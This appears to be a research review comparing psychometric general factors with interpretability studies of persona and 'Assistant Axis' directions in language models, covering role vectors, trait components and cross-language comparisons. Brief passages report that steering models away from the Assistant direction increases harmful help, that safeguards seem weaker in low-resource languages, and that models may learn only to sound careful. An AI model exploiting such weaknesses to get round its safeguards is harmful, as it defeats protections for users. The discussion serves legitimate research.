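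Okada and colleagues showed that models can distinguish the admired end of every trait and move towards it on request. They measured changes in averages, so their results don't show that faking strengthens a first factor in models. They could describe the changes as distortion because each imaginary person had a known personality, whereas the default Assistant has no known personality to compare its answers with.

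In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, mood, values and coping, among other things, without telling the models whom to answer as. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and found that the first component of these scores accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance and the second for 12 percent. If the 45 scores were unrelated, each component would account for about 2 percent, so the models' answers to different questionnaires have a great deal in common. The method may have enlarged the first component, because each score came from the leading factor of its questionnaire, which captures the difference that most divided the models.

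To find out what the component meant, the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. In this role, the models disagreed less on some items, including those about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave these items the most weight correlated with the component at 0.86. The models seem to differ partly in whether they are willing to claim an inner life of their own.

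Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated 300 items, 289 of which had usable data, for inner-life content, social desirability and four other properties. Items about inner life tended towards one end of the component and socially desirable items towards the other, with standardised weights of 0.23 and −0.41 when the analysis included all six ratings. Models at the first end therefore tend to report experiences and accept less flattering statements, while models at the other end tend to deny experiences and describe themselves favourably. But the six ratings explain only 22 percent of the variation in how items relate to the component, so much of its meaning remains unknown.

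Plisiecki and colleagues consider this combination uncharacteristic of human answers and guess that it comes from post-training. Developers may train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. If so, the component reflects two separate habits instilled by the same training, much as good schooling might improve several unrelated abilities. They have doubts about this guess because models from one company can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5, on a scale where the 50 models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1.

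This component describes differences between models, so it can't be assumed to match a direction inside any one of them.

### The traits inside a model

Lu and colleagues looked inside individual models without using self-ratings. They repeated their role analysis with 240 traits and wrote five pairs of prompts for each. One prompt in a pair told the model to show the trait, and the other told it to avoid the trait. Another model scored the replies for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the traits where the prompts made a large enough difference. To get a vector for each remaining trait, they subtracted the average activation when the model avoided the trait from the average when it showed the trait.

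Four components were enough to capture 70 percent of the variance among the trait vectors in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The first must therefore capture at least 17.5 percent in Gemma and Qwen and 10 percent in Llama. These were the most extreme traits on it:

| | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
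| Qwen | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

The order of the traits is similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.81 between every pair of models. The traits in the left-hand column sound like the Assistant, and rather like a person with a high GFP score. But a high GFP score also means being outgoing and open, and neither quality stands out here. The component looks more like "Stability", a narrower factor that some psychologists place between the Big Five and the GFP. Stability combines emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness, while extraversion and openness belong to a second factor.

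Reverse-scoring matters more here than in an ordinary component analysis, because the traits are the cases rather than the measurements. If Lu and colleagues subtracted the average trait vector, as they did with the roles, the balance of favourable and unfavourable words affects the result. Suppose "calm" lies at +2 along some direction and "bitter" at −2. Their average is 0, so subtracting it leaves them at +2 and −2. If the list had contained "forgiving", also at +2, instead of "bitter", subtracting the average would have left both words at 0. The first component is so prominent partly because the list mixes favourable and unfavourable words.

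### When a favourable character is the aim

Employers use questionnaires to learn how applicants will behave in the job, so flattering answers are a problem when they don't match applicants' conduct. Developers, however, train the Assistant to behave in desirable ways. Lu and colleagues describe the aim of post-training as a "helpful, honest, and harmless interlocutor". If the Assistant falls at the admired end of a component, that may be an accurate description of what training produced. Removing desirability from the measure, as psychologists try to do with the GFP, could remove part of the character that researchers want to measure.

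The substantive reading is easier to defend for the Assistant than for people. Van der Linden and his co-authors suggest that evolution favoured people whose behaviour others approved of, so desirable answers on questionnaires reflect a real tendency to behave that way. They cite a study of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, in which men with higher GFP scores had more children. This account of the distant human past remains speculative, whereas selection for approval is a documented step in how language models are made.

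People who judge a model's replies during post-training can approve only of what they see. If they reward replies that sound careful, the model may learn to be careful or merely to sound careful. Post-training therefore has the same problem as a personality questionnaire, on which people can seem better than they are. A component could measure the favourable character that developers intended, or only the manner of speaking that usually goes with it.

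The trait vectors don't separate the two, because a calm reply differs from a flippant one in vocabulary and rhythm as well as in attitude. Several of the extreme traits, such as "whimsical" and "goofy", are matters of style and not vices. In Qwen, some of the clearest moral contrasts are on the third component, which has "benevolent" and "forgiving" at one end and "cynical" and "callous" at the other. Qwen's third role component likewise separates the caregiver and the healer from the saboteur and the smuggler. These traits and roles may also differ on the first component, but they aren't among its extremes. Llama gives more support to the moral reading, since "petty" and "bitter" describe faults of character.

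Manner is arguably part of character, and users may reasonably want an assistant to be calm, just as a doctor's calm helps patients. Tone therefore belongs in a description of the Assistant, but it isn't evidence of honesty or harmlessness. A swindler can be calm, methodical and diplomatic, while a good mechanic may be flippant and irreverent and still refuse to charge for unnecessary repairs. The mechanic should fall closer to the Assistant than the swindler does if the component tracks conduct, and farther away if it tracks tone. Lu and colleagues' trait prompts targeted one trait at a time and left the model to fill in the rest of the character, so a model told to be flippant could also become careless.

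## Do the objections to g apply to role vectors taken from one model?

The objections to g concern a table in which each row is a person and each column is a test. In the table Lu and colleagues analysed, each row is a character played by one model, and the columns are the thousands of numbers, or coordinates, that make up an activation. Several of the objections depend on what the rows and columns are, so they don't apply to this table, though they do apply to tables of benchmark scores, which have the same form as Spearman's.

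| | Ability tests | Benchmark scores | Role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each row | a person | a language model | a character played by one model |
| Each column | a test | a benchmark | an activation coordinate |
| A high value means | good performance | good performance | nothing in particular |
| Correlations between columns | positive | positive | of either sign |

### What changes with the rows and columns

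Ability tests correlate positively with one another, and this pattern, called the positive manifold, guarantees a first component on which every test has a positive weight. Activation coordinates have no such pattern, because no value of a coordinate is a right answer and its sign is arbitrary. An engineer could reverse the sign of one coordinate throughout a model, adjust the weights that use it, and get exactly the same replies, but every correlation involving that coordinate would change sign. Critics therefore can't argue that a positive manifold made role PC1 inevitable.

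Chance doesn't explain role PC1 either. If the role vectors were scattered at random and equally in every direction, the first component would capture only about 0.4 percent of the variance in each of the three models. Role PC1 captures at least 3.7 percent in Llama and 17.5 percent in Gemma, so something makes the coordinates vary together. It could be a single feature, such as a formal tone, since a model usually spreads even one feature over many coordinates. It could also be many separate features that go together because writers tend to combine them in the same characters, which would fit Thomson's idea that a general factor could be the sum of many separate elements.

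The change of columns also affects how researchers name the component. Psychologists know what each test asks people to do, so they can name a factor after its columns. Nobody knows what coordinate 812 means on its own, so Lu and colleagues named role PC1 after its rows, which are the roles. It is as if Spearman had interpreted his factor by listing the pupils who scored highest. This can work, but the interpretation then depends heavily on which roles were included.

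The most important difference from g is that all the role vectors come from one model. A factor found by comparing people may not describe anything inside an individual, as Borsboom argued with the example of Einstein. Role PC1 is a direction in the activations of the model whose behaviour researchers want to explain, so that objection is much weaker here. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that a model's personas largely share the same underlying circuitry, which persona vectors then modulate. If so, a model's 275 characters are more like one person on 275 days than like 275 people. The closest psychological counterpart to role PC1 would then be the day-to-day structure that Schmiedek and colleagues measured within each adult, rather than g.

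A milder form of the objection still applies, because each role vector is an average over many replies. The direction that best separates these averages may differ from the direction in which replies vary within a single role, or in which a long conversation drifts. Researchers would have to measure that variation and drift directly.

### Where the old objections still work

Researchers who compare many language models on many benchmarks face almost the same problem as Spearman. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (each a model run at a particular reasoning or effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4 percent of the variance.

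That is a larger share than psychologists usually report for g, but it adds little information beyond the average correlation. If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.79, the first component's share is 81 percent. The correlations could have several causes. Newer models tend to use more computing power, better data and better post-training. Because these improvements arrive together, they could raise every score without producing a single general ability, much as good nutrition and schooling might raise several separate abilities in children.

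Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the change from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points.

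Kearns, who had traced a similar factor to model size, removed the effect of size from an older set of scores. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Researchers studying models have an advantage over psychologists because they can look up some of the likely common causes, such as model size. But they can't look up general intelligence, and the correlation that remains after these adjustments could still reflect one ability or several.

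A dominant factor can also hide useful detail. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use, leaving out one benchmark at a time. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. This advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, but the result shows why finding one large component doesn't establish how many abilities there are.

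### The first component depends on the list of roles

Critics of g complain that psychologists choose tests that agree with one another. Defenders can answer that test batteries designed for different purposes still produce a general factor. But for role PC1, simple arithmetic shows that a different list of characters might not produce the same component.

Suppose that characters differ in only two ways. Assistant-like roles lie at 4 on one direction and fantastical roles at 0. On a second, independent direction, warm roles lie at 1.5 and cold roles at −1.5, and each group of roles is half warm and half cold. When a fraction p of the roles lies at one of two points a distance d apart, the variance is

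p(1 − p)d²

If half the roles are fantastical, the variance along the direction from Assistant-like to fantastical is 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4.0. The variance along the warmth direction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25, so the first component runs from Assistant-like to fantastical. If only a tenth are fantastical, the variance along the Assistant-like-to-fantastical direction falls to 0.1 × 0.9 × 16 = 1.44, and warmth, still at 2.25, becomes the first component. The switch happens when fantastical roles make up about 17 percent of the list, even though the model and the distance between fantastical and Assistant-like characters stay the same.

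The difference of means also depends on the list of roles. Suppose the default Assistant is at (4, 1), which is at the Assistant-like end of the first direction and slightly towards the warm side. If half the roles are fantastical, the average role is at (2, 0), and the Assistant minus the average role is (2, 1). If a tenth are fantastical, the average role is at (3.6, 0), and the difference is (0.4, 1).

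| | Half the roles fantastical | A tenth fantastical |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from Assistant-like to fantastical | 4.0 | 1.44 |
| Variance from warm to cold | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Share of the first component | 64% | 61% |
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | (0.4, 1) |
| Its cosine with the Assistant-like direction | 0.89 | 0.37 |

The difference of means turns towards warmth because the average role has moved close to the Assistant on the first direction, so the remaining difference is mostly what is peculiar to the Assistant. The difference of means has a cosine of 0.93 with the new first component, so the two methods still agree closely in the second case, although both now measure warmth. Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out an unrepresentative list of roles.

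Lu and colleagues still have good reason to recommend the difference of means, since it always compares the Assistant with something. But the result depends on the comparison group, just as Strong's scale for engineers would have been different if he had compared them with physicists instead of men in general. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar direction from different prompts, sensibly treats the direction as a measuring scale and denies that it is the only one between the Assistant and other personas.

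Qin and colleagues have already shown that the list of roles matters in practice. They chose 75 social roles to cover five levels evenly, from individuals to nations and global bodies, and social scale became the first component. In Qwen3 8B, it captured 52.6 percent of the variance. The direction from small-scale to large-scale roles had a cosine of only 0.23 with the Assistant Axis in that model and 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the Assistant Axis from the activations, the roles kept almost the same order by scale.

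The two lists may still share some structure. Lu and colleagues' second component in Qwen and Llama contrasts collective beings, such as the hive, with individuals. A list designed to cover many social scales could have made a similar direction the first component. But a central bank has little in common with a hive, and nobody seems to have compared the two directions.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose characters by how honest they were. In Llama 3.2 3B, they compared eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, with seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower, and added a default assistant. The first component separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and the default was near the honest group. They got a similar result with five sycophantic personas, including a flatterer,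 and five blunt ones. One would expect this from lists split about evenly between two extremes. The first component also helped detect deception and sycophancy in datasets they hadn't used to find it, so a component can depend on the list of personas and still be useful.

These examples don't show that role PC1 is an accident. Qin and colleagues, and Mahadik and Skapars, each built their lists around a contrast that interested them, while Lu and colleagues wanted a wide range of human and non-human characters. Finding an Assistant-like direction in a broad list is more informative than finding an honesty direction in a list of honest and dishonest people. But a broad list is not a sample from any population. Nobody knows what proportion of all possible characters are ghosts, for example, so role PC1's share of the variance doesn't estimate anything beyond the 275 roles.

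The agreement between models can't settle this either. The roles' loadings on role PC1 correlate above 0.92 between every pair of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but all three models played the same characters, so an unusual mix would have affected all of them. Likewise, Yoo and colleagues got nearly the same Assistant Axis from 30 of the roles, but this would be expected if the smaller list had a similar mix.

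Choosing characters more systematically would help. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured the preferences of fifteen personas and the default among 500 tasks, grouped them by those preferences, and took one from each group. This prevents many similar characters from dominating, but it also gives a rare kind of character as much weight as a common one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used 1,000 personas and repeated its count of effective dimensions on random subsets containing 80 percent of them. That would reveal whether a few unusual personas drive a result, but random subsets keep roughly the same mix as the full list. A stronger test of role PC1 would change the proportions, for example by giving the fantastical roles a tenth of their present weight, to find when a different direction becomes the first component.

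### A contrast built into the role vectors

Lu and colleagues' choice of characters shaped role PC1, and so did their decision to analyse the fully and partly played vectors together. Because of that decision, the rows also differed in whether the model had dropped its AI identity, a difference that doesn't depend on which characters were on the list.

With at most one vector of each kind per role, partial role-play supplied between 39 and 61 percent of Gemma's vectors, 41 to 59 percent of Qwen's and 27 to 73 percent of Llama's. A contrast between two groups adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where p is one group's share of the vectors and d is the distance between the groups. For a given d, this is largest when the groups are equal in size. The contrast between keeping and dropping the AI identity therefore had at least 95 percent of its maximum possible variance in Gemma and Qwen, and at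 least 79 percent in Llama. The actual amount of variance also depends on d, which Lu and colleagues don't report.

The two kinds of vector probably also came from different kinds of role. Lu and colleagues observed that models usually still identify as an AI when they adopt roles such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. A model playing a ghost probably mentions being a language model less often. The engineer and the analyst may therefore lie at the Assistant's end of role PC1 partly because their vectors include many replies in which the model identified as an AI. The published lists of extreme roles don't show which kind of vector each entry is.

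Rerunning the analysis without the partial vectors would show how much they contributed to role PC1. The Assistant Axis would stay the same, because Lu and colleagues used only fully played roles to compute it. If role PC1 came mainly from the range of characters, it would keep nearly the same direction, and the default Assistant would still fall at one end. If the AI identity mattered a lot, role PC1 would explain less variance or change direction, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis would probably fall below the reported 0.71. Lu and colleagues don't report this analysis, and nobody else seems to have published it.

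Dropping the partial vectors would also remove any role that the models seldom played fully, so the result would need careful interpretation. A cleaner test would use only the roles that have both kinds of vector. For each role, we could subtract the full vector from the partial one ("somewhat robot" minus "fully robot"). Averaging these differences over many roles would give a direction for the AI identity with the character held roughly constant. A high cosine between that direction and role PC1 would mean the component largely measures whether the model's responses identify it as an AI.

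Qin and colleagues ran a related check on their own axis. When they kept only the replies that a judge had rated as most fully in character, the roles' order by social scale hardly changed. In Qwen3 8B, the rank correlation between this order and the intended one rose from 0.947 to 0.956. But they had one vector per role, and social scale has little to do with whether a model calls itself an AI, so the check doesn't answer the question for role PC1.

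Some evidence suggests that the split isn't the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues didn't sort the replies for their character traits by AI identity, yet one end of the first trait component also had qualities expected of the Assistant. But that component, too, can change with the list of traits.

### Competence, warmth and the choice of axes

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied 385 traits in Qwen 2.5 7B. The traits came from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each end of a scale, they told the model to play a character known for that quality, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", and asked how it would behave in ten situations. They kept the replies that clearly showed the quality, then subtracted the average activation at one end of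 the scale from the average at the other.

The first component of these 385 directions captured 37 percent of the variance and was about intellect and competence. Scales such as "knowledgeable" to "ignorant", "diligent" to "lazy" and "vague" to "precise" loaded heavily on it. The second captured 22 percent and was about warmth, with scales such as "friendly" to "unfriendly" and "forgiving" to "vengeful". Each of the other components captured less than 10 percent.

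In the 1960s, psychologists found much the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another. Geng and colleagues also compared how traits relate to one another in the model and in the volunteers' ratings, using millions of ratings of about 2,000 characters. The two sets of relations correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 without pairs of near-synonyms. The model seems to have learned which qualities people expect to go together. That makes it less surprising that sober, professional roles form a group, but it also means that a component may reflect how people write about characters more than anything specific to the Assistant.

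Lu and colleagues' first trait component runs from "methodical" and "conscientious" to "flippant" or "goofy", which sounds more like competence than warmth. The component is less clear in Llama, where it also runs from "supportive" to "bitter". A good assistant is supposed to be both competent and warm, so it should probably lie somewhere between the two components. Geng and colleagues leave this open because they wanted to compare the model with human raters, not to locate its default character.

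This is where the rotation objection, familiar from the debate over g, applies to models. The competence and warmth components define a plane, and one can draw any pair of perpendicular axes in it. The share of variance along a direction at an angle θ from the first component is

37 cos²θ + 22 sin²θ

A direction 30 degrees from the competence component, which mixes in some warmth, still captures 33 percent of the variance. Rotating both components by 45 degrees gives two axes that capture 29.5 percent each. One runs from competent and warm to incompetent and cold, and resembles the general favourability that critics see in the GFP. The other runs from competent but cold to warm but incompetent. Scores on these new axes would correlate at about 0.25, whereas scores on the original components are uncorrelated. That lack of correlation is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't show that the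 model uses competence and warmth as separate quantities.

Role vectors have the same freedom, but Lu and colleagues could check their axis against a reference point that Spearman lacked, the default Assistant. It fell within 0.03 of one end of role PC1, even though they had left it out of the component analysis. If every position on a component were equally likely, it would fall that close to one end or the other about 6 percent of the time. The test can fail, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B. Psychologists can't check an axis for g this way because they have no person who is known in advance to embody general intelligence.

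The default Assistant's position therefore gives a reason to care about role PC1 besides its size, but it doesn't fix the direction precisely. In the example with half the roles fantastical, the Assistant at (4, 1) lies exactly at the end of the first direction. If the axis is turned 20 degrees towards warmth, the Assistant is still only 0.04 of the range from the end, and at 45 degrees it is 0.07 from the end. The Assistant would lie near the end of many different axes, including some that mix Assistant-likeness with a good deal of something else.

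A stricter test would compare how well these axes predict something that researchers didn't use to choose them, such as how the model behaves with new characters. Without such a test, the Assistant's extreme position supports the claim that the characters' main differences have something to do with the Assistant, but it doesn't show that role PC1 is the correct measure.

### Character or writing style?

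A ghost and a consultant use different words, so their role vectors would differ even if the model represented nothing about character. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove a style that a character uses throughout. Lu and colleagues averaged over the replies themselves, so style is an obvious alternative explanation for the differences between role vectors.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues makes this objection harder to dismiss. They took replies that Gemma 2 27B had written after post-training and ran them through the base version, which had no post-training. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original, and the default Assistant again fell at one end. Lu and colleagues infer that the model probably acquires these axes before post-training. But both versions processed the same words, so the components would also match if role PC1 largely reflected the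 difference between businesslike and theatrical prose, which any good model of text has to represent.

They also report that the two versions' vectors for the same role had cosines above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because these vectors still contained whatever all the replies have in common. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, even though the only numbers that differ between them have opposite signs. Comparing the components is more informative, because they come from vectors with the average removed.

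Geng and colleagues found that the way a character speaks can differ from the character's personality. They passed the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters through Qwen and compared the results with the volunteers' ratings. For a typical character, the correlation across the 385 traits was 0.33, so the trait directions picked up something real about the characters. But for about 5 percent of the characters, the correlation was negative. Little John, Robin Hood's loyal companion, speaks bluntly, and the model's activations made him look cold and self-interested. Denny Crane, a television lawyer in mental decline, talks confidently and came out as focused and precise. They conclude that their method detects the personality a character's words convey, which may differ from the character's actual personality.

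Some of the distance between the Assistant and a bard may also reflect genre, since the Assistant gives answers and a bard tells stories. *Many Are My Names* examined features that make a model switch between answering as an assistant and telling a story. Strengthening these features also moved the model along the direction between the Assistant and its role-play personas. The paper suggests that playing a character may partly use the same mechanisms as writing fiction.

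*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* records activations at the last token of a prompt that describes the persona, before the model replies, so the style of the model's in-character replies can't affect the vectors. The wording of the description still can. The paper counts how many dimensions the personas occupy but doesn't try to establish what the first one means.

Qin and colleagues came closest to separating a role from its style. They prompted two 8-billion-parameter models to play their 75 roles, such as a worried parent and a central bank governor, but gave every role the same reply text, taken from the model's default answers. The activations over that text still ranked the roles by social scale, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96, so differences in the wording of the replies can't have produced that order.

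A second experiment, using new roles that varied in scale, emotional tone and formality, shows how faint the remaining signal can be. Of the variation that tone and formality left unexplained, scale explained 94 percent in Qwen and 74 percent in Llama at the end of the role description. Those figures fell to 4 and 15 percent while the models processed the identical replies. In Qwen, the axis measured at the end of the role prompt also pointed in a different direction from the one measured over the model's own replies, with a cosine of only 0.16 between them. Even the remaining signal may reflect the prompt, which was still in the model's context, rather than a character that would affect what the model did next.

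No published study seems to have separated style from character for role PC1 or the Assistant Axis. Researchers could do this with two simple experiments. In the first, they would tell a model to be a ghost or a consultant, supply the same neutral reply in both cases, and compare the projections. In the second, they would have the default Assistant answer ordinary questions in the style of a ghost story while keeping its usual judgement about what to help with. If the projection followed the prose in both experiments, the axis would mainly measure style. If it followed the role in the first and stayed near the Assistant's end in the second, the case that it measures character would be much stronger.

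## Is it the same axis in other models, languages and contexts?

Even if the Assistant Axis measures character in one model's English replies, the same reading might mean something different in Swahili or in another model. Psychologists face this problem whenever they compare groups. Before they can say that pupils in one country are more able than pupils in another, they need to know that the test relates to ability in the same way in both countries. They call this requirement measurement invariance.

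To state it exactly, the one-factor equation needs a starting value νᵢ, the average score on test i of people whose standing on the factor is zero:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

If translators choose rarer words for one version of a vocabulary test, people with ability θ might score 30 + 5θ on average on the original and 24 + 5θ on the translation. Two people with the same ability, θ = 2, would score 40 and 34, and the six-point gap would come entirely from the words. If the loading, the number multiplying θ, also changed, so that the translation's average was 24 + 3θ, a one-unit difference in ability would change the score by five points on the original and three on the translation. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weak form of measurement invariance, called metric invariance, in which only the loadings have to match. That is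 enough for comparing differences within each group, but not for comparing one group's level with another's.

Measures can fail this test without any obvious sign of trouble. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard Big Five questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers didn't sort into the five factors found in people. Yet the usual index of internal consistency sometimes looked good.

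### g from one battery to another

The strongest evidence of this kind for g comes from giving the same people different tests. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries in the study of twins raised apart, and found that the three factors were perfectly correlated. Their follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries that 500 Dutch seamen had taken, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors all correlated at 0.95 or higher, except in pairs that included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar pattern puzzles. The lowest of those correlations was 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) also found strong correlations among the general factors of six such tests.

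These are correlations between factors, which exclude whatever is specific to each test, so they are higher than the correlations between people's total scores would be. They are still remarkably high, and hard to explain by any one publisher's choice of tests.

Critics reply that the batteries may simply contain similar mixtures. John Horn, for decades the general factor's most vocal opponent, called it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities. Suppose that there are four independent abilities and that each battery's general factor is in effect a weighted total of them:

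| | Verbal | Spatial | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad battery A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Broad battery B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Narrow battery C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation between two such totals is the cosine between their rows of weights. For A and B it is 25/26, or 0.96, although no general ability exists. Battery C correlates with each of the others at only 0.70. This resembles the Dutch result, in which the broad batteries correlated almost perfectly with each other but less strongly with the narrow one.

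The unusual content of the Dutch batteries doesn't fully answer the critics, because their objection depends on how much the five batteries overlapped with one another, not with those in the first study. The results show that g is largely the same variable whichever broad battery psychologists use, but not whether that variable is one ability or a stable mixture.

### The same roles in three models

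Johnson and colleagues kept the people and changed the tests. Lu and colleagues kept the roles and changed the model. They couldn't compare the components' directions, since coordinate 812 in Gemma has nothing to do with coordinate 812 in Llama. Instead, they measured how closely each role vector aligned with a component in each model, and correlated those loadings between models:

| | Gemma and Qwen | Gemma and Llama | Qwen and Llama |
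|---|---|---|---|
| Role PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Role PC2 | below 0.61 | below 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Role PC3 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.56 |
| Trait PC1 | 0.93 | above 0.81 | above 0.81 |
| Trait PC2 | above 0.70 | above 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Trait PC3 | above 0.72 | above 0.72 | 0.91 |

Among the role components, only the first recurs in all three models, but the later ones may differ less between models than their correlations suggest. When two components capture similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within the plane they span. Two models could therefore share the same plane but have components 45 degrees apart, which would lower the correlation between matching components to about 0.7. Role PC1 is less prone to this if it captures much more variance than the second component. For traits, agreement between models is not limited to the first component.

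A correlation of loadings is closer to metric invariance than to strong invariance. It shows that the models arrange the roles similarly, but not that a given projection means the same thing in each model. A counterpart to Johnson's result would instead require the same model to play a second, independently written list of roles. Qin and colleagues' list of social roles produced a quite different first component.

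It is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the shared method. All three models received the same prompts and questions, and the same judge sorted their replies. They had also learned from overlapping collections of web text, in which roles such as ghost and consultant have typical ways of speaking. But each model wrote its own replies, so the prompts alone didn't guarantee the result, and role PC1 failed to pick out the Assistant in Llama 3.1 70B.

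### What Gemma's base model was reading

If role PC1 comes from web text, it should exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues' comparison of Gemma before and after post-training seems to confirm this. The first three components in one version had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the other. But of the five roles at each end of the first component, the two versions share only the bohemian and the bard at one end and the engineer at the other.

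But the base version only read replies that the post-trained version had written, so the high cosines may describe the text. They show that the base version can represent the difference between a bard's reply and an engineer's, but not that it would use the same direction to produce them. (Lu and colleagues also steered base models along the axis, which is a different kind of evidence.)

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives better support for the idea that characters originate early. It reports that directions for character traits appear very early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with published intermediate versions. Directions taken from a base version still influenced the finished models, although each stage of post-training changed how they were expressed. These directions were for particular traits, not for the Assistant, but they make it more plausible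 that the Assistant is also inherited from pretraining.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured the effects of personas in seven post-trained models, then tried to predict each model's effects on new questions from those of other models and of its own base version. Another model's effects, rescaled to fit, typically accounted for 47 percent of the squared size of the target's effects, while the target's own base version accounted for 62 to 79 percent. The order of characters along one component can therefore be very similar across models even when the full effects of personas are only moderately similar.

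### Thirty-one languages in one model

Languages allow a stricter comparison, because one model uses the same coordinates for all of them. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 languages and extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B for each. Their axis is a difference of means, so the results don't apply directly to role PC1. Subtracting one Swahili average from another removes whatever all the Swahili replies have in common, so the use of Swahili can't by itself change the axis's direction.

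The cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. They tended to be higher for languages with more pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web:

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Mean cosine with English axis | Same, using another extraction method | Replies fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
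| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Two independent runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, not far below the English figure, and Spearman's correction raises the Swahili cosine only from 0.378 to 0.41. The pattern was the same when the researchers included every reply, so the shortage of fully played replies in the rarer languages doesn't explain it either. Tokenization seems to account for part of it, because languages whose words the model splits into more tokens had lower cosines even after adjustment for their share of the web. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and poor ones could also have changed how the characters came across.

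The axes still have much in common. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. In 26 of the 31 languages, the best match for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies".

Chinese was the main exception. It has plenty of web text, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. Its average cosine with the other 29 axes was 0.51, while those 29 averaged 0.785 with one another. Its Assistant end was associated with "adherence" and its other end with words like "funny" and "guys". The researchers suggest that the Chinese-speaking Assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese. If this guess is right, the "Assistant" combines different traits in different languages.

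An axis can still be useful in another model, language or context even if it has a low cosine with the axis fitted there. If replies vary mostly in a few directions, two axes can rank them alike while differing greatly in the directions where replies barely vary. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found something similar when it fitted a separate preference direction for each of seven personas. The directions were only weakly aligned, yet one persona's direction predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments in nine languages, pushing the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis.

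Projection levels were a bigger problem than directions. Lu and colleagues had chosen a minimum projection for keeping a model in character. The default Assistant's average was above that minimum in English and below it in all 30 other languages. Yoo and colleagues infer that the Assistant is closer to role-play in languages with less text, which would fit earlier evidence that its safeguards are weaker there. But they projected the default Assistant's average activation with nothing subtracted. If writing in Swahili itself lowers the projection onto the English axis, every Swahili reply will score lower whatever character produced it, just as rarer words lowered every score on the translated vocabulary test. Measuring how far the played characters also shift would help separate the two explanations.

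### Personas, topics and user turns

Readings can also depend on the conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated users who asked for help with code, wanted something like therapy, or discussed AI consciousness. Replies stayed near the Assistant's usual range in the coding conversations and moved away from it in the other two kinds. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's reading. Lu and colleagues interpret low readings as drift away from the Assistant, and some of the replies were plainly bad. But a good reply to a grieving person also differs from a good reply about a software bug, so part of the shift could reflect the subject.

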